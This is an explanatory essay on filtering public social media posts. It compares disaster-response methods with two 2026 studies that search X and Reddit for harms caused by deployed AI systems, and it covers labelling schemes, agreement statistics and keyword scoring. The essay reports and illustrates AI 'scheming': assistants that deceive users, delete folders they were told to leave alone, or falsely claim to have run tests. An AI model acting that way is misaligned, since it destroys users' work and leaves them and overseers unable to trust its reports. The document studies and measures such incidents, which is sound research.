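# Using public social media posts to detect harms from deployed AI systems: what disaster-response filtering offers and what it misses

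## How disaster-response teams use public posts, and how AI harms differ

Crisis informatics is the study of how people produce, share and use information in disasters, including on social media. Much of the practical work is filtering the millions of posts that people publish during a flood or an earthquake to find the few that a rescuer or relief agency can use. The aim is situational awareness, which means knowing what is happening, where, and who needs what, well enough to act. More recently, researchers have begun to filter posts for harms that AI systems cause in ordinary use, such as a coding assistant that deletes its user's files or a chatbot that someone comes to depend on. Both jobs involve finding a few relevant posts among many, but disaster teams can rely on several things that people searching for AI harms mostly lack.

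When Hurricane Harvey struck Texas in August 2017, Houston's 911 line received more than 56,000 calls in 15 hours, compared with about 8,000 on a normal day. People who could not get through posted their addresses on Twitter instead. According to CBS News' *Assisted Living Facility Residents Airlifted To Safety* (2017), the son-in-law of a care home owner in Dickinson tweeted a photograph of elderly residents sitting in deep floodwater around 10 a.m. on 27 August and pleaded for help, then tweeted around 1 p.m. that they were safe. The timing alone does not establish whether the tweet led to the helicopter rescue. Many people doubted the photograph, according to the fact-checking site Snopes (2017), but the city's emergency coordinator confirmed that fifteen residents had been evacuated.

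Zou, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Social Media for Emergency Rescue*, later searched for all such pleas. They bought 47 million tweets that contained storm words or the names of rescue organisations, and kept the original English ones with a five-digit number beginning with 77, as ZIP codes around Houston do. That left 3,062 tweets, which they read by hand. They found 1,865 that asked for rescue, of which 1,667 gave a full address. After they merged repeats and dropped addresses they could not match, 824 separate places remained. About 41 percent of those places were in zones that federal flood maps rated as minimal risk, which is useful for planners to know. The filter missed tweets in Spanish or without a ZIP code, so the number of people asking for help was probably higher.

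### From newsgroups to language models

People were organising online in emergencies well before Twitter existed. In *Processing Social Media Messages in Mass Emergency*, Imran, Castillo and colleagues (2015) trace the practice to newsgroups and email during the 1998 Indonesian protests, followed by a bulletin board that ran for ten days after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Their first example involving Twitter is the 2007 wildfires near San Diego.

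In *Microblogging During Two Natural Hazards Events*, Vieweg, Hughes and colleagues (2010) studied tweets from two emergencies in the spring of 2009, the Red River floods in North Dakota and Manitoba and a run of grassfires in Oklahoma. They searched Twitter for a few terms such as "red river" and "okfire", narrowed the results to 95 local people, and read those people's tweets one by one. Roughly half of the tweets about the emergency carried an update on the situation, such as a water level, a closed road or an evacuation (56 percent for the fires, 49 percent for the floods). But 40 percent of the fire tweets named a place, compared with only 18 percent of the flood tweets. Vieweg and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the hazards, since everyone along the Red River knew where the river was, while a grassfire could break out anywhere. Because people leave out what their readers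 already know, a search that depends on the omitted words will miss their posts.

Reading posts by hand does not scale, so the field spent the next few years developing substitutes. *Tapping into Social Media in Crisis* (Lewis, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that after the 2010 Haiti earthquake, responders received more than 5,000 text messages an hour, over 80 percent of them in Haitian Kreyòl, and relied on the Haitian diaspora to help make sense of them. It dates the first Twitter classifier, a program that assigns each post to a category, to the Oklahoma tornadoes of 2013. The World (2016) reported that when Typhoon Haiyan hit the Philippines later that year, the tool MicroMappers gathered 230,000 tweets in 48 hours and cut them to 55,000 by discarding retweets and irrelevant posts. Volunteers then clicked through the rest, and their clicks refined the algorithm. Kruspe, Kersten and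 Klan, in *Review article*, describe the same movement from keywords through crowdsourcing to machine learning. They criticize developers for usually training models only once, on a fixed set of past disasters, which leaves the models poor at handling a new one.

Large language models ease that problem because a team can describe a category in a prompt instead of labelling thousands of examples. After the earthquakes in Türkiye and Syria in February 2023, a group at the Qatar Computing Research Institute worked with the United Nations Development Programme on 94 million tweets, of which about two million named a place in the Turkish disaster area. *AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring* (Al-Emadi, Imran and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model found 72 percent of the relevant posts in a test sample of 500, while keyword matching found 13 percent. The group turned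 the model's output into district maps of missing people, shelter needs and calls for help. The model dates from 2024, so at least this comparison came after the emergency. During the flooding around Hat Yai, Thailand, in November 2025, volunteers used AI to sort over 20,000 messages overnight, checked the results and passed them to field teams, according to Thairath Online's *‘Teng’ Reveals Using System to Sweep Flood Data from Social Media* (2025). The figures come from a party leader's Facebook post, which gives no count of people reached.

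It is unclear how much of this research gets used. Lewis and colleagues reviewed 355 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found only 26 that described an application to a real crisis. They could not tell how many of those systems anyone in the crisis community had adopted. Many of the 250 studies in another recent review still used the older method of collecting posts by keyword, according to AlphaGalileo's *How social media data and analytics are informing disaster management research*, a press release on that review.

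### The steps, on one night in 2012

Whatever tools they use, disaster-response teams follow seven basic steps: define what counts, collect posts, classify them, remove repeats, verify what is left, count it, and act. When Typhoon Pablo hit the Philippines in December 2012, teams carried out nearly all of these steps in a single night.

At 3 p.m. Geneva time on 5 December, the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, asked a network of volunteers to find every picture or video of damage or flooding tweeted over two days and deliver them by 5 a.m. This request defined which posts counted as relevant. For the second day's tweets, the volunteers collected posts using hashtags endorsed by the Philippine government, and software removed retweets and anything without a link. Some repeats were therefore removed before classification, as often happens when this saves labour. Paid online workers then opened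 the links to check whether each led to a picture or a news article, and whether the post gave enough information to place it on a map. According to the Standby Task Force, one of the volunteer groups, more than 20,000 tweets from the two days had been reduced to 138 by morning, most with coordinates, and the file reached OCHA at 4.55 a.m.

OCHA used the volunteers' data to make the first official UN crisis map based entirely on social media, according to iRevolutions' *How the UN Used Social Media in Response to Typhoon Pablo (Updated)* (2012). The later steps, verification and evaluation, were the weakest. The volunteers' account describes checks on whether a link showed damage and where, but none on whether the damage was real or recent. One reader of the blog suggested comparing the data with a ground survey six months or a year later, and another asked how anyone could measure the map's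 effect. Someone replying from OCHA's side conceded that it was "very difficult" to connect such work to a specific decision, and added that the office had the same trouble with its regular maps.

The first step is harder than the Pablo request suggests because, as Kruspe and colleagues point out, whether a post is relevant depends on who is asking. A national agency wants an overview, while a fire crew wants the one message with an address in it, so a filter that suits the agency can be useless to the crew.

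### Measuring a filter

Suppose 1,000 posts mention a coding assistant, and ten of them correctly report that it deleted somebody's files. The base rate, the share of all posts that are relevant before filtering, is 1 percent. A crude classifier might flag every post that contains "deleted my". That phrase is an n-gram, a run of n consecutive words (here, two). Suppose the classifier flags 20 posts, of which eight are real reports and twelve are about other things, such as people deleting their own accounts. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are relevant, is 8 out of 20, or 40 percent. Its recall, the share of all relevant posts that it flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80 percent.

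The same classifier is less precise when the harm is rarer, so base rates matter a great deal in searches for uncommon harms. If only one post in 10,000 is a real report, the same error rate produces about 120 false alarms for at most one correct detection, and precision falls below 1 percent.

These numbers don't show whether any files were lost. That requires ground truth, an independent record of what happened, such as a backup log. Researchers also use the term more loosely. The "ground-truth dataset" that Al-Emadi and colleagues built consists of 500 tweets labeled by category, so it can show whether a tweet asks for shelter, but not whether anyone lacked it.

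### Two studies that search for AI harms

Two research teams published studies of this kind on AI in 2026, one using X (formerly Twitter) and one using Reddit.

In *Scheming in the wild* (the X study), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London searched X for screenshots and shared transcripts in which an AI system seemed to deceive its user or act against instructions. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 they collected 3,391,950 posts, then narrowed them to 895 credible reports and finally to 698 separate incidents. They wanted evidence from real use because laboratory tests cannot show how common such behaviour is outside the laboratory, and existing incident databases depend heavily on news stories and can take weeks or months to add a case.

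*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026; the Reddit study), from the University of Edinburgh and Google, has a much broader scope, counting fears about AI as well as losses. The researchers gathered 5.7 million posts from 1,000 subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, between 1 January 2025 and 30 June 2026, and kept the 575,000 that a language model judged to describe an AI harm. They wanted to build a taxonomy of harms from users' own accounts rather than an expert list, and to track how the complaints change over time.

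### What disaster teams have that AI monitors lack

The ZIP code was the most useful part of the Harvey filter. Only about one in 25,000 of the tweets that Zou and colleagues started with were rescue requests, a lower base rate than in the invented example above, yet 61 percent of the tweets with a "77" number were genuine requests. The X study had no equivalent search term, and only about one in 205 of the 183,420 posts that passed its first automatic screening later scored as clear evidence. The comparison is rough, since Shaffer Shane and colleagues instructed their screening model to let borderline posts through, but the difference is large and probably due mostly to location information. Fewer than 1 percent of tweets carry coordinates, but people who need a boat in a flood will type their address. Someone whose AI assistant has wiped a folder has no reason to give an address, and it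 would be of little use to an investigator because the same model serves users everywhere. Filtering by product name can help, but people mention the big chatbots constantly and for many different reasons.

Disasters also have dates, which help researchers decide which posts to collect. Zou and colleagues could begin on the day the storm was named, and Vieweg and colleagues needed six days of tweets for the Oklahoma fires. The Red River floods took 51 days, so the start and end of a disaster can also be unclear. Some AI harms do arrive on a particular day, and Rowe and colleagues found sudden spikes in posting that matched events on specific platforms. But dependence on a chatbot has no first day from which to start a search. A monitor for AI harms therefore has to run all the time and establish what an ordinary week looks like before it can recognise a bad one. Earthquake detection shares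 this problem only in part.

AI harms may have no agreed name, whereas a storm has an official name and, within hours, hashtags, sometimes endorsed by a government. Hashtags are of limited help, since 54 percent of the Harvey rescue requests contained none, but the people posting at least agreed on what was happening to them. A person grieving because a company has withdrawn an AI companion, a growing theme in the Reddit study, might write about a breakup, an update or a death. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had to pair the names of AI products with words for deception and expressions of shock, knowing that this would bring in many irrelevant posts.

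Instruments also measure floods and earthquakes. In March 2009, the river gauge at Fargo recorded a crest of 40.82 feet, a reading that did not depend on what people tweeted. Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto (2026), in *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting*, used this kind of record to assess over 200,000 posts about six earthquakes. They gave a language model each post together with the US Geological Survey's estimate of the impact at that location, and had it rate how plausible the post was from 1 to 5 and how confident it was in that rating from 0 to 100. They caution that the estimate is not ground truth, because a single street can fare much worse than its district, but it does come from outside social media. The nearest equivalent for an AI harm is the developer's log of the exchange, which outsiders normally cannot see. Even a complete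 log would not cover some of what people complain about, such as the fear that a company has used their data without permission.

Finally, a disaster has many witnesses. In one neighbourhood of northeast Houston, 14 of 334 households asked for rescue on Twitter, and each request made the others easier to believe. AI harms, by contrast, tend to happen to one person at a screen. The 895 credible reports in the X study described 698 incidents, so at least 501 of the incidents, or 72 percent, were reported in only one post. Other harms have no witnesses, since a person whose data has leaked through an AI tool may never learn of it.

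Public posts can give people monitoring AI harms more direct evidence than they give disaster-response teams. A chatbot user can post the conversation itself, which is sometimes a word-for-word record of the event, while a flood victim can post a photograph of the water. Shaffer Shane and colleagues therefore built their search around such records. They regard the share links that some chatbots generate as impossible to doctor. Screenshots are easier to fake, but unlike share links, they can show what an AI agent did outside a chat window.

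## Deciding which posts count as evidence of harm

Before a team can filter posts, it has to write down what the filter should find. Disaster researchers have done this many times, usually by having people label thousands of tweets to train and test classifiers. The labels record whether a post is about the disaster, whether it contains useful information, what kind of information that is, and sometimes whether anyone can act on it.

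### How disaster researchers label posts

Olteanu, Vieweg and Castillo (2015), in *What to Expect When the Unexpected Happens*, built CrisisLexT26, a collection of about 1,000 labelled tweets from each of 26 crises in 2012 and 2013. They hired online workers, mostly from the country where the disaster happened. At least three workers labelled each tweet, and the majority decided the label. The workers first judged whether a tweet was related to the crisis and whether it was informative, meaning it helped a reader understand the situation. "Pray for Boulder, Colorado" was related to the 2013 floods but uninformative, while a report of homes washed away was both related and informative. On average, 89 percent of the tweets were about the crisis, and 69 percent of those were informative. The workers then sorted the related tweets by type of information, such as damage, advice or sympathy, and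 by source, such as an eyewitness or a news outlet.

In *HumAID*, Alam, Qazi and colleagues (2021) labelled over 77,000 tweets from 19 disasters. Its categories, which reflect what OCHA and other humanitarian organisations need to know, are caution and advice, sympathy, urgent needs, displaced people, injured or dead people, missing or found people, damage to infrastructure, rescue and donation efforts, other relevant information, and not humanitarian. An eleventh label, "don't know or can't judge", is for posts the labellers couldn't classify. Later studies tend to leave these posts out. *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* (2026) omits them, and *Multi-Stakeholder Disaster Insights from Social Media Using Large Language Models* (2025) omits "other relevant" posts too. Omitting them makes the test cleaner, but a live filter can't skip the posts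 that people find hard to judge.

Neither collection has a label for posts that someone should act on. The TREC Incident Streams track, a contest for disaster classifiers that the US standards institute NIST hosted from 2018 to 2021, came closer. It produced 136,263 labelled tweets from 98 events, according to *Incident Streams 2021 off the Deep End* (Buntain, McCreadie and Soboroff, 2022). Paid assessors chose from 25 information types and gave each tweet one of four priority levels, from low to critical. The organisers tagged six types as actionable because they ranked highest on average priority: requests for goods or services, requests for search and rescue, calls for people to move, and reports of emerging threats, new sub-events and available services. By the final year, reports of available services ranked below official statements, which weren't on the list, so which types count as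 actionable depends on the sample.

"Informative" can also mean different things in different datasets. An update on the suspects in the Boston bombings helps a reader understand the situation, so it would be informative in CrisisLexT26. In *CrisisMMD* (2018), a collection of tweets with images, "informative" means useful for humanitarian aid, so the same update probably wouldn't qualify. Kruspe and colleagues try to resolve such differences by nesting the terms. Related posts mention the event, relevant posts contain actual information about it, and informative posts contain information that is useful to whoever is searching. They call a post actionable if it is relevant and informative for a particular user or purpose.

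How useful a photograph of damage is depends on who will use it. OCHA asked its volunteers for such photographs after Typhoon Pablo. But the TREC assessors, who judged how urgently an emergency officer needed to see each tweet, gave them the lowest average priority of any kind of image. Zade and colleagues (2018), in *From situational awareness to actionability*, interviewed and surveyed responders on the premise that relevance varies with a person's role. *Actionability in a Situation Awareness world* draws on fieldwork with emergency call centres and first responders to argue for tools that gather information they can act on.

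### What a monitor of AI harms has to decide

The people who might use a monitor of AI harms differ at least as much. A developer wants a fault that engineers can reproduce, while a regulator may care mainly about who got hurt. Their definitions of evidence of harm are likely to differ on at least four points.

One question is whether the harm must already have happened. Rowe and colleagues distinguish risk, the chance of something bad, from harm, an actual setback to someone's interests, autonomy or lived experience. They also count fears, because they treat fear itself as a setback. One Reddit user in their data had discussed intrusive thoughts with a chatbot, deleted the account, and was still terrified that the chats would leak. The distress was real whether or not anything leaked. But counting fears means that a frightening news story can raise the total even if no AI system has done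 anything new.

A monitor also has to decide whether to accept second-hand accounts. Olteanu and colleagues defined eyewitness reports broadly enough to include a tweet from someone whose mother was trapped at home. A similar allowance makes sense for AI harms, since a person whom a chatbot has drawn into a delusion may not be the one who posts about it, but it also lets in more hearsay. In the Reddit study, over 70 percent of posts describe harm to the person posting, so only a minority raise this problem.

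Misuse is harder to separate from system failure. A voice-cloning tool works when a fraudster uses it to clone a voice, whereas an assistant that deletes the wrong files has malfunctioned. The victims may lose just as much in either case, but the remedies differ. Posts often don't make clear who was using the tool. When two researchers in the Reddit study checked a model's answers to that question, they agreed with each other on only nine of twelve answers.

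Deciding which posts count also means separating nuisance from injury. Rowe and colleagues found that 45 percent of the posts they studied fitted the category "user frustration", often alongside another harm. Many were routine complaints that the researchers consider a low priority for policymakers. Dropping these complaints would make the total easier to interpret but could hide the early stages of a more serious fault.

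### Two working definitions

Shaffer Shane and colleagues were looking for scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its user or developer did not intend. They also accepted behaviour that was only covert or only misaligned. They had a language model score each post from 0 to 9 for the strength and credibility of the evidence. Irrelevant posts get 0, ordinary errors 1, and claims without evidence 2. A 3 or 4 means that there is some evidence but an innocent explanation remains plausible. For a 5, the lowest score that counts as an incident, a transcript or screenshot must clearly show the behaviour, and a mundane explanation must be less plausible than a scheming-related one. The evidence can still be partial, or the behaviour minor. Higher scores require stronger evidence and more serious conduct, and no incident reached 9. (The instructions also say to give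 0 to any post without a transcript, which contradicts the 2 for unsupported claims, but neither score reaches the cutoff.)

The number of incidents depends heavily on the cutoff. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cutoff of 6 would have left 182.

The model rated harm separately from this score, on a scale based mainly on how much work it took to put things right. An incident could count even if it had no bad consequences. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told the model to exclude or heavily penalise hallucinations with no apparent strategic purpose, complaints about political bias, and behaviour that a user had deliberately provoked. They also told it to ignore how alarmed the poster sounded.

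Rowe and colleagues looked for posts about negative concerns or outcomes, direct or indirect, from the use of AI. Hypothetical harms counted only if the post clearly expressed something like anxiety, dread or distress. They excluded posts that named no AI tool, complaints about "bots" that mentioned no AI capability, and general complaints about account access or company policy. They developed these rules by labelling two sets of posts by hand, 124 and then 310, and revising the instructions when they found recurring mistakes. They also excluded every post under 50 words.

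A language model then coded six features of each post that passed:

- who was affected
- who was using the AI tool
- what the author wanted from posting, such as advice or debate
- how severe the author seemed to consider the harm
- what kind of data was involved, if any
- which AI capability was involved, if any

Severity here is how serious the post's author considers the harm, which is close to the opposite of the X study's approach. That suits a study of lived experience, but a large loss described calmly could rank below a small one described furiously.

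### How far people agree

If two people follow the same instructions and label a post differently, the total depends partly on who did the labelling. The simplest check is the share of posts on which they agree, but two people who nearly always answer "yes" will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two of the CrisisLexT26 researchers labelled 200 randomly chosen tweets and reached a kappa of 0.80 for information type and 0.73 for source. The TREC organisers lacked the resources to have several people label each tweet, so they have no comparable figure.

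The X study uses quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa for numerical scores in which the penalty for a disagreement is the square of the gap between the two scores. A one-point gap has a penalty of 1, and a three-point gap has a penalty of 9. The statistic is 1 minus the ratio of the total penalty to the penalty expected by chance. Two expert reviewers independently scored 52 posts and reached 0.70, so their total penalty was 30 percent of the chance level. By a common rule of thumb, this is "substantial" agreement.

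The agreement result is weaker evidence that people agree at the cutoff. If one person scores a post 4 and another scores it 5, the measure applies its smallest penalty for disagreement, yet that difference decides whether the post counts, and about three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also chose the 52 posts themselves, mixing examples of each behaviour with posts they thought showed nothing. I expect people would agree less on a run of borderline cases.

 

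Rowe and colleagues instead had two researchers review the taxonomy labels that a model had already given to 60 posts and judge whether all, some or none of each post's labels were right. The researchers agreed on 43 posts (71.7 percent). Kappa was only 0.309, while Gwet's AC1, which Rowe and colleagues prefer, was 0.645.

Both statistics use the formula above but calculate chance agreement differently. In kappa, chance agreement rises as answers pile up in one category. When the two researchers checked the labels for who was affected, for example, one approved all 14 and the other approved 12. They agreed 86 percent of the time, but kappa was exactly 0 because the expected chance agreement was also 86 percent. Gwet's AC1 uses this instead:

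$$p_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

$K$ is the number of possible answers, and $\pi_k$ is the average share of answers in category $k$. This quantity shrinks when answers are concentrated in one category. AC1 for the same 14 labels was 0.835.

For the taxonomy labels, the published figures imply a chance agreement of about 59 percent under kappa and 20 percent under AC1. Whichever estimate is better, the two researchers disagreed on 17 of 60 posts. Both saw the same suggested labels, so they probably agreed more than they would have without them. They agreed more often on whether the model had correctly judged a post to be about AI harm, matching on 90 percent of 100 posts, with a kappa of 0.783.

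### Four posts under both definitions

The invented posts below show how the definitions affect the number of posts counted. The first three stand for posts that are longer than 50 words and name the AI tool.

| Post | X study | Reddit study |
|---|---|---|
| A developer shares a screenshot of a coding assistant deleting a folder that it had clear instructions to leave alone. | Scores 6, counts | Counts; the author is both the user and the person affected |
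| Someone is losing sleep over the thought that old chatbot conversations will leak. There is no screenshot. | Scores 0, doesn't count | Counts, because of the distress |
| A man says that a caller used an AI tool to copy his voice and took $4,000 from his grandmother. He attaches the bank record. | Scores 0 as deliberate misuse, doesn't count | Counts; a relative is affected and a fraudster is the user |
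| "It says it ran the tests. It never ran them." A screenshot of the log shows this, and the author lost nothing. | Scores 5, counts | Doesn't count, because it is under 50 words |

The X study's rules give two incidents and the Reddit study's rules give three harm posts. Only the deleted folder is in both sets. The X study's rules exclude the grandmother's $4,000 loss but include the tests that caused no loss, which is reasonable in a search for deceptive behaviour but would be odd in a count of injuries. A regulator interested only in actual losses would count the folder and the $4,000, or just the folder if they also required first-hand accounts.

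For disasters, Kruspe and colleagues suggest getting around this by labelling posts with basic concepts and letting each user combine them into a definition of what is actionable. The Reddit study's codebook partly allows this, since a user could select only the posts whose author was affected and considered the harm severe. But none of its six features records whether the harm had happened or the author only feared it. The taxonomy doesn't reliably separate the two either, because its category for leaks of personal information covers both actual and feared leaks. Anyone who wanted to count only harms that had happened would have to reread the posts.

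## Collecting posts with keywords and n-grams

Platforms rarely let outsiders download every post, so most collections begin with a search, and any post the search misses is unavailable to later steps. Disaster researchers have usually searched with a few keywords and hashtags chosen by hand. In *CrisisLex*, Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues (2014) measured how much these searches miss and built a better list of terms from labelled tweets.

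The researchers obtained two sets of tweets for each of six disasters from 2012 and 2013, including Hurricane Sandy and the Boston Marathon bombings. One set matched keywords that other research groups had picked, such as "alberta flood" and "#abflood". The other contained tweets with coordinates inside the affected area, whatever their wording. Only about 12 percent of this second set concerned the disaster, but the researchers could use it to test the keywords. On average, the keyword searches had a precision of 85 percent but a recall of only 33 percent, so they missed about two-thirds of the tweets about the disaster from the affected area.

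Adding keywords didn't reliably fix this. Four terms found 39 percent of the relevant tweets about Sandy, while 17 terms found only 25 percent of those about the Boston bombings. A storm with a well-known name is probably easier to search for. The keywords also brought in more tweets from news organisations and fewer from eyewitnesses than the location search did. That would be a serious fault in a search for AI harms, which depends on people describing what happened to them.

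The researchers couldn't collect every tweet and filter afterwards because Twitter's live feed accepted at most 400 search terms and never returned more than 1 percent of all tweets. If a search matched more than that, Twitter sent a random sample of the matches. The researchers therefore needed the best list of up to 400 terms.

### Scoring each term

For each disaster, paid workers labelled 10,050 tweets, half from each set, as directly related, indirectly related or unrelated. The researchers then listed every word and two-word phrase that occurred in at least 0.5 percent of the tweets, after cutting words to their stems so that "flooding" and "flooded" counted as one. One way they scored these terms was with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a term $t$ and a class of posts $c$ occur together than they would by chance:

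$$\mathrm{PMI}(t,c)=\log_2\frac{P(t,c)}{P(t)\,P(c)}$$

Here $P(t,c)$ is the share of all posts that contain the term and belong to the class, $P(t)$ is the share that contain the term, and $P(c)$ is the share that belong to the class. A PMI of 0 means the term provides no information about the class. Each additional point doubles the chance that a post containing the term belongs to the class.

In an invented sample of 10,000 labelled posts, 200 report harm, a base rate of 2 percent. "Deleted my" occurs in 30 of the harm posts and 45 of the others. Of the 75 posts that contain it, 40 percent report harm, which is 20 times the base rate, so its PMI is $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3. But searching for it would find only 15 percent of the harm posts. Searching for "AI" would find 90 percent of them (180 of 200), but also 8,800 of the others. Of the 8,980 posts that contain it, 2 percent report harm,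 the same as in the whole sample, so its PMI is practically zero.

"AI" has a low PMI score because nearly every post in this sample mentions it. It would score high in a random sample of all posts on X, since most of them are about something else. Because PMI scores depend on the sample, a keyword list built from posts about chatbots may not suit a search of a whole platform.

Olteanu and colleagues went one step further and subtracted a term's PMI with unrelated tweets from its PMI with related ones. The result simplifies to a comparison of how common the term is in each group:

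$$\log_2\frac{P(t\mid\text{related})}{P(t\mid\text{unrelated})}$$

"Deleted my" occurs in 15 percent of the harm posts and 0.46 percent of the others, so it scores about 5.0. The researchers also tried the chi-squared statistic, a standard test of whether two things occur together more often than they would by chance.

### From scores to a working list

PMI gives high scores to distinctive terms, but these can be too rare to make a good search, so the researchers also tried combining each term's score with its frequency in relevant tweets. To find terms that would work in future disasters, they averaged each term's score across disasters and multiplied the average by $1/(1+e^{-n/2})$, where $n$ is the number of disasters in which the term appeared. This factor is about 0.62 for a term from one disaster and 0.92 for a term from five.

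To reduce overlap, the researchers then kept only the higher-scoring of any two terms that appeared together in more than half of the tweets, which freed a place for another term. In the invented sample, suppose "wiped my" occurs in 25 harm posts, but 20 of them also contain "deleted my". Adding "wiped my" to the search finds five new posts and raises recall from 15 to 17.5 percent. If "without asking" occurs in only 20 harm posts, but none of them contains "deleted my", adding it instead raises recall to 25 percent.

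Finally, they let the list grow during the event. The program collected tweets with the general list for three hours, assumed that most of them were relevant, and added the new hashtags that occurred most often. This finds names such as "#okc" that nobody could have known in advance. To test the whole procedure, the researchers built a list from five of the disasters, tried it on the sixth, and repeated this until each disaster had been the test case. The average results show how much precision each gain in recall cost:

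| Search | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords chosen by experts | 85% | 33% |
| Terms with the highest PMI scores | 58% | 34% |
| PMI combined with frequency | 44% | 53% |
| The same, without overlapping terms | 40% | 64% |
| The same, plus hashtags from the first three hours | 42% | 70% |
| The same, plus the experts' keywords | 42% | 74% |
| Frequency alone | 16% | 86% |

Removing overlapping terms raised recall by 11 percentage points and lowered precision by only four. Editing the list by hand was less successful. When workers removed the names of places, people and storms, both precision and recall fell. When they kept only words that seemed strongly tied to disasters, recall fell sharply, apparently because ordinary words such as "power" and "water" had matched many of the relevant posts.

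The lists outperformed the experts' keywords most at the start of a disaster, when they found 20 to 40 percentage points more of the relevant tweets. The gap then narrowed, perhaps because more people adopted the standard hashtags. Lists updated every 24 hours found more tweets later on, but the updates barely improved the balance between precision and recall. The published vocabulary has 380 terms, according to Temnikova and colleagues (2015), and the CrisisLex website offers tools for building new vocabularies.

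### Adjusting the method for rare harms

Olteanu and colleagues say that their method can be applied to any subject, but some of its settings suit samples in which relevant posts are common. About 54 percent of their labelled tweets concerned a disaster. At a base rate of 2 percent, the 0.5 percent minimum would discard a phrase that occurred in 49 of the 200 harm posts and nowhere else, even though it would be the best term in the sample. Their version of chi-squared scores a term zero unless it occurs in more related posts than unrelated ones, so "deleted my", which occurs in 30 harm posts and 45 others, would score zero. They also dropped words of one or two characters before forming phrases, which would remove "my", "AI" and model names such as "o1".

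A programmer could change all of these settings in an afternoon. Labelling is a bigger obstacle. Getting 200 examples of harm requires labelling 10,000 posts at a base rate of 2 percent, and two million at a rate of one in 10,000. The practical solution is to sample from places where people discuss the harm a lot, but then the scores apply to those places and may not hold on X as a whole.

### Smoke words in car forums

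The closest precedent for a consumer product is *Vehicle defect discovery from social media* (Abrahams, Jiao and colleagues, 2012), which looked for reports of faults in online forums for owners of Hondas, Toyotas and Chevrolets. The researchers first extracted the 200 words that people used most often to describe faulty components in the complaints database of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. From each forum, they then took the 1,500 threads that mentioned those components most.

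Labellers needed expertise to decide which threads described a defect. In a pilot, pairs of business students agreed on 82 percent of threads, but they often didn't know what a part did or how long it should last. The researchers replaced them with automotive engineering students, who wrote two pages of rules and reached a kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.96. The engineering students sorted threads into safety defects (which could lead to serious injury or death), performance defects (such as a broken radio), and everything else.

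Abrahams and colleagues then gave each word a weight:

$$\text{weight}=\frac{d_{\text{defect}}+0.001}{d_{\text{other}}+0.001}$$

The two values of $d$ measure the word's frequency in defect threads and in other threads, and the 0.001 prevents division by zero. This is much the same comparison as the CrisisLex score, without the logarithm. A second version compared safety defects with everything else. The researchers kept only words that had a high weight in both the Honda and the Toyota forums, so that the list wouldn't depend on one brand, and held back the Chevrolet threads for testing. They called these words "smoke words", which include "skid" and "crash", according to FI Magazine's *manufacturers mine for vehicle defects online*. The researchers used only single words and left longer n-grams for later work.

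They also tried looking for angry or unhappy posts, but this failed to pick out the safety threads. Safety threads contained 26.7 negative words per thousand, compared with 27.6 in other threads, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They also contained significantly more positive words (32.6 per thousand compared with 29.7). Measured with a dictionary of negative words from finance, safety threads were much less negative than the rest. Owners complained bitterly about air conditioning and joked about minor collisions, while one man with a safety defect simply wrote that his speedometer was stuck at 0 and he didn't know how to get it working. In a follow-up, *An Integrated Text Analytic Framework for Product Defect Discovery*, Abrahams, Fan and colleagues again found that distinctive terms were strong indicators of defects and that sentiment was not.

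These results suggest that a monitor shouldn't use how strongly people feel to decide which AI failures are dangerous. Someone may be furious that a chatbot has become less chatty but report a wrong drug dose calmly. Sentiment might still help find complaints in general. The results can't rule that out, because every thread in the 2012 sample already mentioned car parts.

Car researchers also had two advantages that are hard to reproduce for AI. The regulator's database gave them a starting vocabulary that didn't come from social media. AI incident databases could provide one too, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they found on X. Car parts also have settled names, such as "brake", that apply to every make, whereas a user whose AI agent deletes the wrong folder has no faulty component to name.

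### How the X study searched

Shaffer Shane and colleagues built their search from four lists, which they combined like this:

> AI term AND (scheming term OR reaction term) AND (image OR chatbot share link)

The AI terms are mostly names of companies, models and products, along with general words such as "chatbot" and "neural network". The scheming terms come from 175 base words and phrases, which the researchers expanded into variants. They range from researchers' jargon ("gradient hacking", "instrumental convergence") to phrases an ordinary user might write ("without asking", "made up", "turned on me"). The reaction terms include "wtf", "yikes", "terrifying" and a skull emoji. Altogether there are more than 1,000 keywords.

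Like the experts' keywords in the CrisisLex experiment, the scheming terms were ones the researchers thought likely to appear in relevant posts, but their list is far broader. It includes "plan", "problem", "feedback" and "safety", so an advertisement for a company's AI plan meets the conditions if it has a picture. "Agentic" is on both the AI list and the scheming list, so a post needs only that word and an image. "Meta", "cursor" and "opus" are names of AI companies or products, but also ordinary words. These broad terms probably help explain why the first automatic screening removed 94.6 percent of the posts, and why only about one collected post in 3,800 became a credible report.

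A wide search makes sense if missing a report is worse than processing an irrelevant one. The car study doesn't rule out that reaction terms can catch a report of something that has no name yet, because the person posting it is startled. The search can still collect calm posts if they contain a scheming term.

The image requirement is stricter. It follows from the study's definition of evidence, which requires a transcript. It probably removes many jokes and general complaints, but it also removes every text-only account, including those from people whose employers don't let them share screenshots. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention confidentiality as one reason to expect under-reporting.

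People monitoring AI harms have to keep adding new product names to their keyword list, whereas disaster teams have to learn a new hashtag at the start of each event. The AI list includes "clawdbot", "moltbot" and "openclaw", which are successive names for the same open-source agent, all used within the study's five months. A list written in October 2025 and never updated would have missed many posts about the agent, including some of the most serious cases.

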